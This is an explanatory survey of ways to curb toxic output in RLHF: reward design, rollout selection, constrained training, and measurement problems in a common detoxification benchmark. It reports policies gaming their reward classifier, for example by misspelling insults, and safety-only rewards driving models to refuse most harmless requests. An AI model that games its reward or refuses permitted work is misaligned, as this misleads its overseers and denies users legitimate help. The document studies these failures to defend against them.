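# Data curation, reward models and constraints as defences against toxic output in RLHF

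## How RLHF works and where toxic output can be stopped

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model using people's judgements of its answers. People compare sample answers and mark the ones they prefer. A second model, called the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and engineers then adjust the language model so that its answers earn higher scores from the reward model. OpenAI used RLHF to turn GPT-3, which continued whatever text it received, into InstructGPT, which followed instructions. ChatGPT later made the method famous. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) treats RLHF as one stage of post-training, the work that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant.

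RLHF trains a model on text it generates itself, so if an abusive answer scores well, the next version of the model is more likely to write something like it. Engineers can defend against this at three points in the training loop. They can change the scoring to penalise toxic answers, choose which answers the training step uses, or train for helpfulness under an explicit limit on harm.

### One round of training

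RLHF starts from a model that can already follow instructions. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues first fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations that hired labellers wrote for about 13,000 prompts. For another 33,000 prompts, labellers ranked four to nine answers per prompt. The researchers used those rankings to train the reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single score. The difference between two answers' scores estimates the log odds that a labeller would prefer one to the other.

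The language model is then trained in rounds. During this training it is called the policy, because it is a rule that gives each possible answer a probability. In each round, the policy samples an answer to every prompt in a batch. Each prompt and its sampled answer form a rollout, which the reward model scores.

Training on that score alone eventually goes wrong because the reward model only approximates human judgement, and the policy drifts towards text that the reward model overrates. Lambert describes an experiment by Bai and colleagues (2022), who split their preference data in half, built a reward model from each half and trained a policy against one of them. After around 150,000 training samples, further gains on that reward model were no longer matched by gains on the other.

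To slow the drift, engineers keep a frozen copy of the starting model, the reference model, and subtract a charge that grows as the policy's answer probabilities move away from it. This is the KL penalty. The full objective is

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\, r(x,y) \;-\; \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} \,\right]$$

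In this formula, $\theta$ is the policy's parameters, $x$ is a prompt from the prompt set $D$, and $y$ is an answer that the policy samples. $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over those prompts and answers. The reward model's score is $r(x,y)$, and $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ are the probabilities that the policy and the reference model give to the answer. The number $\beta$ sets the penalty's strength. The logarithm, averaged over the policy's answers, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

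In practice, the reward model's score applies to the last token of the answer (a token is a word or a piece of one), and the KL penalty applies to every token. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) reports a $\beta$ of 0.05 for most runs and 0.0325 for runs with larger reward models. At 0.05, the penalty is about 0.035 points of reward for a token to which the policy gives twice the reference model's probability.

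The KL penalty lowers the policy's reward for text that the reference model would rarely write. If the reference model readily writes abuse, the policy can keep doing so with almost no penalty, so the KL penalty is not a defence against toxicity. Lambert reports that most RLHF implementations still used it in 2026, though many training runs for reasoning models switch it off.

Whether training should make an answer more or less likely depends on how its reward compares with the reward expected. A score of 1 is good on a prompt where the policy usually gets 0, but poor where it usually gets 2. The advantage is an estimate of this difference. The expected reward normally comes from a value function, an additional model that predicts at each token how much reward is still to come. In its simplest form, the advantage at token $t$ is $A_t = G_t - V(s_t)$, where $s_t$ is the prompt plus the answer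 so far, $G_t$ is the reward that actually followed (minus the KL penalties), and $V(s_t)$ is the value function's prediction.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) turns advantages into changes in the policy. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, designed it so that several update steps could reuse one batch of samples without wrecking the policy. It maximises

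$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_t\left[\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\big)\right], \qquad \rho_t=\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

The average $\mathbb{E}_t$ now runs over the tokens in the batch, $a_t$ is the token that the policy wrote at position $t$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ is the policy that sampled the batch. The ratio $\rho_t$ therefore starts at 1 and measures how far the update has moved that token's probability. The clip function replaces a ratio outside the interval from $1-\varepsilon$ to $1+\varepsilon$ with the nearer end of the interval, where $\varepsilon$ is a small number such as 0.2. Once the ratio leaves this interval in the direction the token's advantage favours, the token contributes no gradient.

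Clipping improved performance considerably when Schulman and colleagues tested it on seven simulated robot tasks. They scaled the scores so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. The average score was 0.82 with clipping at $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and −0.39 with neither clipping nor a penalty.

After a few such steps, the updated policy replaces the old one and generates new answers for the next round. Answers that became more likely in one round are sampled more often in the next.

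Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) does not use a value function. Instead, it samples several answers to the same prompt. In the version that the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes, each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. GRPO keeps PPO's clipped objective, but it normally gives every token in an answer the same advantage and includes the KL penalty in the objective as a separate term.

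### What a negative advantage does to a toxic answer

Ordinary supervised fine-tuning makes every example in the dataset more likely, so a toxic example pushes the model towards toxicity. In RLHF, the sign of the advantage determines whether a rollout becomes more or less likely, so training on a toxic rollout with a negative advantage makes that text less likely.

Suppose a slur had a probability of 0.10 when the policy sampled it, its advantage is negative, and $\varepsilon$ is 0.2. The update steps lower the probability until it passes 0.08, where the ratio falls below 0.8 and this token stops contributing for the rest of the round. If other rollouts in the batch instead raise the probability to 0.13, clipping does not block this token's gradient, which keeps pushing the probability back down. Either way, the decline takes many rounds and requires toxic rollouts, so deleting every toxic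 answer from the batch also removes the examples that train the policy to avoid them.

The advantage is relative, so a toxic answer with a bad score can still have a positive advantage if the value function predicted a worse score. Under GRPO, if every sampled answer to a provocative prompt is abusive, the least abusive one scores above the group's mean and becomes more likely. Lowering the probability of one text also makes other texts more likely, and nothing in the training step ensures that those are civil.

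### Toxic text and harmful text

Studies of detoxification use "toxicity" to mean abusive or hateful text, and in practice whatever a classifier scores as toxic. Ouyang and colleagues scored their models' output with the Perspective API, an automated tool for rating toxicity, and also asked labellers to rate it. *A Snapshot of Influence* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used one hate-speech classifier to provide the reward and another to test the finished model.

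Harmfulness is broader than toxicity, and most work on constraints measures harmfulness. In *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan et al., 2023), crowdworkers checked each question and answer against 14 categories of harm and called the pair safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. One example in the paper is the question of how to become a serial killer. A full answer would be harmful but might contain no abusive words, so a hate-speech classifier could easily fail to flag it.

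Toxic text is also not always harmful. Ouyang and colleagues point out that it can be useful to someone building a toxicity detector. They at first asked labellers whether an answer was potentially harmful, but dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the text. Scoring text for abuse with a classifier is cheaper and easier to repeat than asking labellers about harm, but a fall in toxicity is weak evidence of a fall in harmfulness.

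### How a run teaches harmful output

The most direct route to toxic output is a reward that favours it. While collecting training data, Ouyang and colleagues prioritised helpfulness to the user, even where a request was potentially harmful. They asked labellers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluations. Consistent with that choice, InstructGPT wrote less toxic text than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful output, about equally toxic text without such a request, and much more toxic text when the prompt asked for it. The optimisation worked correctly here, making the policy better at what the labels rewarded, so ordinary preference training can make toxicity worse.

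A sound reward can still produce a bad update if the advantage estimate is wrong. Hu and colleagues looked for the training records that most harmed learning in FrozenLake, a small game in which an agent crosses a grid without falling into holes. They compared each record's advantage with a more reliable estimate, averaged over many trajectories. Many of the most harmful records had advantages with large errors and the wrong sign, so poor moves were rated better than expected and good moves worse. In MiniGrid, another navigation game, they found agents that received a positive advantage even when they moved away from the goal. They did not repeat this diagnosis on a language model, where reliable advantages are much harder to compute. The update is calculated the same way, though, so a toxic answer with a mistaken positive advantage would become more likely.

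Training can also favour a harmful answer when the reward accounts for harm, because a single number combines harmlessness with helpfulness. In the serial-killer example, Dai and colleagues expect annotators to rank the full answer above the refusal for helpfulness and below it for harmlessness. If training adds the two judgements together, the harmful answer gets the higher total when its gain in helpfulness outweighs the harm.

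### Three places to intervene

An invented example shows where each defence acts. A user asks for a note to a neighbour who keeps blocking the driveway, and the policy samples two answers. Answer A is a short, polite request. Answer B is longer and more persuasive, cites the parking rules, and uses an ethnic slur for the neighbour. A reward model trained only on helpfulness gives A 1.0 and B 2.0, and the value function predicts 1.5. The advantages are therefore −0.5 for A and +0.5 for B, so the update makes the note with the slur more likely and the polite one less likely.

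**Changing the reward.** Suppose a toxicity classifier gives B a probability of 0.9 and A a probability of 0, and twice that probability is subtracted from each score. B drops to 0.2 and A stays at 1.0. Once the value function has adjusted to an average of 0.6, the advantages are +0.4 for A and −0.4 for B, so training now makes the slur less likely. A weight of one would be too small, because B would still score 1.1 and beat A. The classifier matters as much as the weight, because a slur it misses receives no penalty.

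**Choosing the rollouts.** If the reward is unchanged and B is dropped from the batch, the push towards the slur disappears, but A still has its advantage of −0.5, so the step makes the polite note less likely. If the reward already penalises toxicity and B's advantage is −0.4, dropping B discards a useful correction. A filter that checks only whether an answer is toxic will therefore make mistakes in both cases, and it needs to account for the effect of training on the answer. Hu and colleagues estimate this effect from gradients and remove rollouts that appear to work against the expected reward. *Dr. Post-Training* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a small set of target data to guide which training samples shape each update step. A filter that targets the reward also inherits the reward's faults, so it is unlikely to remove answer B if the reward model scores B highly.

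**Changing the optimisation problem.** This approach scores helpfulness and harm separately. The reward model still rates B above A, but a cost model, which scores how harmful an answer is, gives A −1 and B +1. Training then seeks the highest average reward among policies whose average cost stays under a limit, as in the method of Dai and colleagues. A weight on the cost, the Lagrange multiplier, rises while the policy exceeds the limit and falls while it complies. Once the weight passes 0.5, B's combined score drops below 1.5 and A's rises above it, so A takes the lead. The advantage over a fixed penalty is that nobody has to guess the weight in advance. But because the limit applies to average cost, the policy can still produce the note with the slur if its other answers are harmless enough.

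## Setting up a detoxification run and measuring its result

Three studies of rollout selection test their methods on the same small task, which is to train an older open model to continue provocative text without becoming abusive. The studies are *A Snapshot of Influence* (Yuzheng Hu and colleagues), *Dr. Post-Training* (Pingbang Hu and colleagues) and *RL-IF* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026). The task comes from Hugging Face's *Detoxifying a Language Model using PPO*, a worked example for TRL (Transformer Reinforcement Learning), the company's open-source training library. It needs little compute, but the usual way of measuring its result is weak, because all three studies score English text with a classifier built for Danish.

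### The recipe

The starting model is GPT-Neo 2.7B, a text predictor with 2.7 billion parameters that has not been trained to follow instructions. Hugging Face also trained versions with 125 million and 6 billion parameters, and fit the largest on a single GPU with 40 GB of memory.

The prompts come from RealToxicityPrompts, a dataset of about 100,000 English sentences from the web, which Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues published in 2020. They split each sentence into a prompt and a continuation and scored both parts with the Perspective API. Hugging Face kept only prompts with a toxicity score above 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, because a policy that rarely writes toxic text gives training little to correct. Training converged equally well with prompts of 5 to 8 tokens and of 15 to 20 tokens, but longer prompts led the model to write more toxic text. As a compromise, training uses the first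 10 to 15 tokens of each entry.

The policy continues each prompt for up to 30 tokens, and a hate-speech classifier scores the continuation. The reward is the classifier's raw logit for "not hate". A logit is the number that a classifier computes for each class before converting the numbers into probabilities. If $z_n$ is the logit for "not hate" and $z_h$ the logit for "hate", the probability of "not hate" is

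$$p_n=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(z_n-z_h)}}$$

Hugging Face also tried this probability and the logarithm of the toxicity score as rewards, and found that training converged most smoothly with the raw logit. A likely reason is that most continuations are already harmless, so their probabilities are all close to 1. When $z_n-z_h$ grows from 4 to 6, the probability rises only from 0.982 to 0.998, so a slightly better answer earns almost no extra reward. The raw logit has no upper limit, but this means the policy can keep increasing its reward by writing ever blander text after the abuse has gone. The raw logit also leaves out $z_h$, so the reward can rise without any fall in the probability of hate.

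The later studies keep this outline but change the training settings, as the two most fully documented versions show.

| Setting | Yuzheng Hu and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Rollouts per round | 256 | 64 |
| Rounds | 109 | 300 |
| Total rollouts | about 27,900 | 19,200 |
| Passes over each batch | 4 | 4 |
| Learning rate | 0.00001 | 0.000005 |
| Test prompts | 400 whole comments | 200 comments, cut at 2,000 characters |

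Liu and colleagues also dropped PPO's clipping and relied on a KL penalty with $\beta = 0.4$, eight times the 0.05 mentioned earlier. The two penalties are not directly comparable because the reward models use different scales. Replacing the logit with a probability, which cannot exceed 1, also requires retuning $\beta$. Liu and colleagues, like Pingbang Hu and colleagues, trained low-rank adapters (LoRA), small matrices added to a frozen model, instead of all the weights.

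TRL still supports PPO (Hugging Face, *PPO Trainer*), but the trainer's interface has changed since the detoxification example was written, so the old code needs adapting.

### What the recipe leaves out

GPT-Neo was not trained to refuse requests or hold a conversation. A modern chat model has usually had safety training and would seldom answer these prompts with abuse, so many batches would contain no toxic rollouts. Hugging Face had a mild form of this problem with its 6-billion-parameter model, whose reward improved little during training because the original model was not especially toxic. A method that speeds up learning on GPT-Neo might therefore have far fewer toxic rollouts to use on a chat model.

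The prompts are fragments of web sentences with no request, earlier conversation turns or system instructions. The task therefore cannot test how a policy responds when a user asks for an insulting message or provokes it over several turns. Cutting an entry at 10 to 15 tokens can also remove the words that gave the prompt its toxicity score.

Thirty tokens is roughly one or two sentences, so this recipe would not reveal whether a long answer starts politely and turns abusive later, or repeats a slur while summarising a document. Learning from one training signal per short continuation is also much easier than working out which sentence of a long answer caused a bad score.

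The reward does not measure usefulness, so the policy can earn a high score by changing the subject. Only the KL penalty discourages this. The recipe is a reasonable way to check that a training loop works and to compare methods with little compute, but finding out whether a defence keeps an assistant helpful requires separate tests of helpfulness and over-refusal.

### Scoring the continuations

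The usual test set is Wiki-Toxic, a collection of comments from Wikipedia discussion pages. The evaluator takes comments labelled toxic, has the model continue each one for 30 tokens, and averages a classifier's toxicity probability over the continuations. These prompts come from a different source than the training prompts and are much longer, so they are more likely to elicit toxic text.

Hugging Face reported results on 400 such prompts for each model. The last column below is calculated from its published standard deviations, assuming the two sets of scores are independent.

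| Model | Mean before | Mean after | Reduction | Standard error of the reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo 125M | 0.163 | 0.115 | 0.048 | 0.020 |
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | 0.188 | 0.092 | 0.097 | 0.019 |
| GPT-J 6B | 0.170 | 0.151 | 0.019 | 0.021 |

The reduction for the 2.7B model is about five times its standard error, so sampling noise is unlikely to explain it. The reduction for the 6B model is smaller than its standard error and may not be real. Comparing the two models' scores prompt by prompt would give a more precise answer. The errors would still cover only the choice of test prompts and the sampling of text, and a second training run could give a different result. Liu and colleagues trained each method with three random seeds, which gives some idea of that variation.

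It makes sense to report both the mean toxicity probability and the share of continuations above a threshold, with the threshold fixed before training starts. Models with the same mean can behave differently. If one model writes ten continuations scoring 0.95 and ninety scoring 0.02, and another writes a hundred that all score 0.113, both have a mean of 0.113. At a threshold of 0.5, the first has a toxic share of 10% and the second has a share of 0%. The share is easier to interpret, but it depends on the threshold, and a score of 0.5 from one classifier does not mean the same as 0.5 from another. It also misses improvements that do not cross the threshold.

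Gehman and colleagues used a stricter measure. They sampled 25 continuations per prompt and recorded the highest score and how often at least one continuation reached 0.5. If each continuation has a 5% chance of being toxic, the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 is $1-0.95^{25}$, or about 72%. This measure suits a service that answers the same kind of prompt many times. Its values are far higher than a share calculated from single continuations, so the two should not be compared directly.

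Liu and colleagues sampled at temperature 1.0 and top-p 1.0, which draws tokens from the model's full probability distribution. Lower values of either setting favour likely tokens and would hide abuse that the model writes only occasionally. Always taking the most likely token hides it almost completely. The starting and trained models need identical settings, ideally the ones users will get.

The choice of test prompts can affect a model's toxicity score more than the training does. In Hugging Face's first comparison of models, GPT-Neo 125M had a mean score of 0.020 on a subset of RealToxicityPrompts before detoxification. Its score on Wiki-Toxic, also before detoxification, was 0.163. The classifier probably changed as well, so the prompts may not account for the whole eightfold difference. Comparing toxicity scores from studies with different set-ups therefore tells you little.

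The code that prepares the text needs checking too. The evaluation script in *evaluate the toxicity of detoxified models* (younesbelkada, February 2023) uses the same test set, sample size and answer length as Hugging Face's results. It removes the prompt from the generated text by searching for an exact copy. If decoding changes even a space in the prompt, the search fails and the toxic prompt is included in the score. Scoring only the tokens after the prompt's last position avoids this. The script is also meant to shorten long prompts to 2,000 tokens, but the line that does this cuts the number of prompts in the batch instead, which has no effect at the default batch size.

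### Why the judge must differ from the reward classifier

As with any reward model, the policy drifts towards text that the classifier overrates. If the classifier misses insults with unusual spelling, the policy can raise its reward by misspelling its insults. If the same classifier also measures the result, this change will look like a drop in toxicity. Liu and colleagues give this as their reason for using a separate judge.

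It is easy to grade a policy with its own reward model by mistake. Hugging Face's *Measurement Card for Toxicity* describes a toxicity metric whose default classifier also supplies the reward in the detoxification recipe, so anyone who loads the metric without naming another model will do this. Naming a different model is not enough by itself, because two classifiers trained on the same labelled data can easily share blind spots.

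### A Danish judge for English text

All three rollout-selection studies use da-electra-hatespeech-detection as their judge. Its model card, Alexandra Institute's *Danish ELECTRA for hate speech (offensive language) detection*, describes it as detecting whether a Danish text is offensive. The institute built it on Ælæctra, a Danish language model, and trained it on social media posts that people had labelled in collaboration with the Danish broadcaster DR. The institute has not released those posts.

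The studies probably took their judge, the Danish model, from Hugging Face. The measurement card uses it as the example of an alternative to the default, and in *The example script seems to not work*, ybelkada posted an example that runs it on two English sentences. The 2023 evaluation script also loads it for English Wiki-Toxic comments. Yuzheng Hu and colleagues say they followed Hugging Face's set-up.

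The judge is not very accurate even in Danish. *Hate Speech Detection*, part of the documentation for DaNLP, the Danish toolkit that includes the model, reports an F1 score of 48.6 for finding offensive posts in a Danish test set. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged posts that are offensive, with recall, the share of offensive posts that the model flags. If the two were equal, the model would miss about half of the offensive posts, and about half of its flags would be wrong. DaNLP reports no accuracy figure for English.

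The judge and the reward classifier also measure different things. The reward classifier's definition of hate covers abuse aimed at group characteristics such as religion or ethnic origin, while DaNLP defines offensive text as text that contains profanity or an insult. Calling someone an idiot is therefore offensive but not hate, so a policy could avoid everything the reward classifier counts as hate and still produce text that even an error-free judge of this kind would label offensive.

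Some simple arithmetic shows what a poor judge does to a result. Let $t$ be the true share of toxic continuations, $a$ the chance that the judge flags a toxic one, and $b$ the chance that it flags a harmless one. The measured share $m$ is then

$$m = b + (a-b)\,t$$

With invented values of $a = 0.5$ and $b = 0.05$, training that cuts the true share from 20% to 5% lowers the measured share from 14% to about 7%. The improvement looks smaller than it is, but the two models are still ranked correctly. So the Danish judge can be informative about English as long as it flags toxic text more often than harmless text. It may do so through words the two languages share, such as "idiot" and "nazi".

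This reassurance fails if $a$ or $b$ changes during training, which can happen because training changes the text. A policy that moves to shorter sentences or blander topics could trigger fewer false alarms, which would lower the measured share even if the true share stayed the same. Switching to insults with no Danish equivalent would have the same effect.

Pingbang Hu and colleagues checked for this kind of error by scoring their *Dr. Post-Training* runs with three toxicity judges besides the Danish one. The gains held under all three, so the Danish judge alone is unlikely to have produced the study's ranking of methods. The check did not cover the runs in the other two studies, and a judge's average score still can't be read as the true rate of toxic output. All three studies are therefore better evidence of which method did better within a study than of how toxic any of the models is.

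Anyone repeating the evaluation should also check which model they load, because the card loads a version whose name ends in "-small", whereas Yuzheng Hu and colleagues link to one ending in "-base".

### Errors that most toxicity classifiers share

Even a toxicity classifier built for English would make mistakes, some of them well known. Hugging Face warns that these classifiers can be biased and recommends comparing detoxified models for fairness and diversity before using them.

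*The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) showed that classifiers trained on common datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English as offensive compared with other tweets. A policy trained with such a classifier as its reward learns to avoid the dialect as well as the abuse.

Words such as "gay" and "Muslim" occur often in abusive comments, so classifiers can learn to treat the words as signs of abuse. Dixon, Li and colleagues documented this in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (2018). The easiest way for a policy to lower its toxicity score under such a classifier is to stop mentioning the groups.

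Someone who reports or condemns a slur may have to repeat it. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues built *HateCheck* (2021), a set of targeted tests, and found that the classifiers they examined often flagged such quotations as hateful.

These errors do the most damage when the reward classifier and the judge share them, because the evaluation then counts the loss of harmless text as a success. A practical check is to write a few hundred harmless sentences that use the affected dialects, contain identity terms or quote abuse, and measure how often each classifier flags them. Comparing how often identity terms appear in the policy's output before and after training would show whether the policy has learned to avoid them.

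The Perspective API is no longer a good choice for a new project. Jigsaw, the Google unit that runs it, has announced that the service will end after 2026. Once it closes, nobody will be able to score new text on the scale that RealToxicityPrompts used.

Several open-weight models can take its place. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, released in 2025, sorts text into safe, controversial and unsafe. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, from the same year, classifies text against a written policy supplied with it, so an evaluator can specify that quoting a slur to condemn it is acceptable. Both cover many kinds of harm besides abuse, so a toxicity evaluation should use only the relevant category or policy. A downloaded model also has the advantage of a fixed version.

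The best way to test any judge is against a sample of continuations labelled by hand. Evaluators should include text from both the starting model and the trained one, and calculate the judge's accuracy separately for each, because this is the only direct way to see whether $a$ and $b$ have changed.

### What to log from the first step

Measurements should start before the first update, on a fixed set of prompts that training never uses. Without that baseline, it is impossible to tell later whether the policy improved or was never very toxic. Five quantities are worth recording at regular intervals:

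- **Reward.** Record the average and the spread. If the average keeps rising while judged toxicity stays flat, the policy is probably exploiting the reward classifier.
- **Judged toxicity.** Record the mean and the share above the threshold, from a judge that plays no part in training.
- **KL distance.** Record the average before multiplying by $\beta$. A sudden jump often means that the learning rate is too high. Hugging Face found that its largest models collapsed easily for that reason.
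- **Fluency.** Liu and colleagues measured perplexity under GPT-2 Large, a separate language model. A perplexity of 50 means that the model was on average as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely ones.
- **Diversity.** Liu and colleagues used Distinct-2 and Distinct-3, the shares of two-word and three-word sequences that are different from one another across all the output, and the rate at which four-word sequences repeat within a continuation.

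Fluency and diversity should be interpreted together, because a policy that repeats one polite sentence can have a low perplexity. As a rough guide to normal values, the unfiltered baseline of Liu and colleagues had a median perplexity of 50.5 on Wiki-Toxic prompts, a Distinct-2 of 0.72 and a Distinct-3 of 0.92, and fewer than 1% of its four-word sequences were repeats. Distinct scores fall as the amount of text grows, so every measurement should use the same number of continuations.

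Liu and colleagues compared fluency and diversity between models at the same level of toxicity. This is fairer than comparing them at the same training step, where the less toxic model may simply have moved further from the reference model. Making this comparison after a run requires saved checkpoints. The continuations are also worth saving, because they take up little space and a better judge can rescore them later.

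## Making the reward penalise toxic answers

Engineers can use a single classifier, people's comparisons of answers, a mixture of scores or written rules to build a reward that penalises toxicity. Most of these designs cut harmful output sharply in experiments. They differ mainly in how many harmless requests the trained policy still answers and which harmful answers the scoring misses.

### A toxicity classifier as the whole reward

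For chat models, researchers replace the hate-speech classifier in the detoxification recipe with a guard model, a language model fine-tuned to label text as safe or unsafe. A chat model rewarded only for safety can earn that reward most easily by refusing to answer.

Alibaba's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes training Qwen3-4B, a small chat model, on harmful requests and jailbreaks (prompts worded to get round a model's safety training). An answer earned 1 if the guard model Qwen3Guard classified it as safe and 0 otherwise. WildGuard, a different guard model, classified 64.7% of answers as safe before training and 100% afterwards, but the refusal rate rose from 12.9% to 96.6%. Many of those refusals were correct, because the test set had 2,000 harmful prompts and only 210 harmless ones. But if the refusal rate covers the whole set, the trained model must have refused at least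 134 of the harmless prompts, nearly two thirds.

In *Don't Walk the Line*, Ball and Haupt (2026) got a much better result from a guard-only reward, but they did not reward low toxicity. Their method, Boundary Guidance, is meant for a model whose answers pass through a filter. The filter blocks an answer when the guard's probability of "unsafe", $t$, reaches 0.5, and the reward is the distance from that threshold, $|t-0.5|$. Answers with $t=0.02$ and $t=0.98$ both earn 0.48, while one with $t=0.45$ earns only 0.05. The policy therefore learns to write answers that the filter can classify with confidence, whether they are safe or not.

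Ball and Haupt trained Qwen2.5-7B this way and had GPT-4.1 rate the harmfulness of the filtered output from 0 to 3, counting blocked answers as harmless. GRPO cut the average harmfulness score from 0.19 to 0.03 and left helpfulness almost unchanged at about 2.7 on a scale from 1 to 4. PPO cut the harmfulness score only to 0.16, which was not a statistically significant change. Ball and Haupt ran each set-up once and PPO needed different settings, so these results do not show that PPO is worse for this purpose.

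It is also unclear how much the guard contributed. Training the same model with a general-purpose reward model and no guard brought the harm score to 0.03 as well. On Gemma-2-9B the guard did make a difference, with a score of 0.01 against 0.11 for the general reward model. The low cost in helpfulness was fragile too:

- A policy with 0.5 billion parameters ended up refusing almost everything, and its helpfulness fell from 2.13 to 1.40.
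- With a weaker guard, ShieldGemma-2B, the 7B model's helpfulness fell from 2.99 to 2.10.
- When Gemini 2.5 Flash replaced GPT-4.1 as the judge, the original 7B run showed a loss of 0.24 points.

In one variant, Ball and Haupt rewarded *higher* unsafe scores on harmful prompts because they expected blatant answers to be easier to block. The filter still missed some of these answers, and the harm score of a 14B model rose from 0.14 to 0.27.

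The form of the score matters as well as its source. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, using Jev, a commercial judge that returns the probability that an answer is harmful. On harmful prompts, the reward was one minus that probability. On other prompts, it was one minus the probability that the answer was a refusal, which removes the incentive to refuse everything. For comparison, some Llama runs used the harm probability rounded to a yes or no.

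Rounding the reward to yes or no threw away most of the training signal. GRPO learns nothing from a group of answers that all score the same. With eight answers per group, this happened in 92% of the harmful-prompt groups when the reward was yes-or-no and in 70–75% when it was a probability.

Rounding also increased the harm that Jev missed. Lee and colleagues counted the answers to harmful prompts that Qwen3Guard flagged as unsafe but Jev confidently passed. Their share rose from 2.4% to 3.9% of answers in one run and from 2.0% to 3.7% in the other with the yes-or-no reward, but fell from 1.5% to 0.5% and from 1.7% to 1.3% with probabilities. A graded score is therefore the better default, which fits Hugging Face's experience that training went most smoothly with the raw logit.

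### A preference model trained on harmlessness comparisons

A harmlessness preference model is a reward model trained on comparisons in which annotators mark the less harmful of two answers. If $s(x,y)$ is its score for an answer, training minimises the pairwise preference loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(s(x,y_w)-s(x,y_l)\big)\right], \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

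Here $y_w$ is the answer that the annotator preferred and $y_l$ is the other answer. The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.13 when the preferred answer scores 2 points higher, and 2.13 when it scores 2 points lower.

Comparisons can capture differences that a safe/unsafe label cannot, such as the difference between a courteous refusal and a preachy one. But the loss depends only on the gap between two scores. Adding 10 points to every answer's score leaves the loss unchanged, so a score of zero has no particular meaning. The model can therefore rank two abusive answers correctly without marking either as unacceptable.

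When annotators judge only harm, they also tend to prefer refusals, so the policy learns to refuse. *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (2025) reports that PPO trained only on harmlessness scored highest on harmlessness but poorly on helpfulness, while PPO trained only on helpfulness did the reverse.

Earlier work had found the same problem even when the training data included helpfulness. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained a reward model on ordinary helpfulness comparisons and ratings by experienced safety annotators. In a human evaluation, the resulting policy produced no disallowed content, but it wrongly refused 15.3% of the requests it should have answered, compared with 1.9% for a policy trained without the safety ratings.

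Kim and Lee (2024), in *Adversarial DPO*, measured evasive answers directly. They trained a model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, and tested it on conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot. Toxic answers fell from 4.7% to 0.1%, while evasive ones rose from 35.1% to 56.0%. They then added a penalty on toxic replies that the model had generated. With that version, 1.2% of answers were toxic and 33.9% were evasive, so toxicity can fall sharply without a large rise in evasion.

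### Adding helpfulness and harm together

The usual answer to evasiveness is to score helpfulness as well. The simplest combined reward is

$$R = r - w\,c$$

where $r$ is the helpfulness score, $c$ is the cost (a score for harm) and $w$ is a fixed weight.

Suppose someone asks for a joke about a colleague to tell at a leaving party. Answer A is very funny but mocks the colleague's nationality. It scores 3 for helpfulness and 2 for cost. Answer B is milder and scores 1.5 for helpfulness and −1 for cost.

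| Weight $w$ | A: $3-2w$ | B: $1.5+w$ | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.6 | 1.7 | A |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | tie |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.5 | B |

A gets the higher reward while $w$ is below 0.5, and B does above it. The weight sets how much extra helpfulness makes up for each point of harm. At $w=0.4$, the 3 extra points of harm in A lower its reward by only 1.2 points, less than the 1.5 points it gains in helpfulness. Whoever picks 0.4 accepts the insult in return for a better joke, probably without knowing it, and the decision doesn't appear in the training log.

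The trade-off between helpfulness and toxicity can also change by accident. If the team retrains the helpfulness model and its scores double, A gets 6 and B gets 3, and the tie moves to $w=1$. A run with $w=0.7$ would then favour A, where before it would have favoured B.

GRPO makes the choice near a tie more abrupt. Answer A leads by 0.03 points at $w=0.49$, and answer B leads by the same amount at $w=0.51$. GRPO divides by the spread of rewards in the group, so if the group contains only these two answers, it pushes the model toward the higher-scoring one as strongly as if the gap were 3 points.

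*Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026), whose method applies such weights without a reward model, gives an example of how the harmlessness weight affected Qwen3-4B's response to a request for sexually explicit writing. Trained with a weight of 0.8, the model flatly refused. With a weight of 0.5, it still declined to be explicit but offered a romantic scene instead.

*Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) calculates how GRPO behaves in a simplified model with a main reward and a less trusted secondary one. No single conservative weight on the secondary reward was safe in every setting, so a small weight does not guarantee that the policy will ignore a doubtful score. Constrained training avoids guessing the weight by adjusting it during the run.

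Other researchers have kept the weights fixed and changed how they combine the scores. *GD²PO* (2026) handles the rewards for usefulness and harmlessness separately within a GRPO-style update, and its best variant had the highest overall average on both models tested. Three simpler designs have more detailed results.

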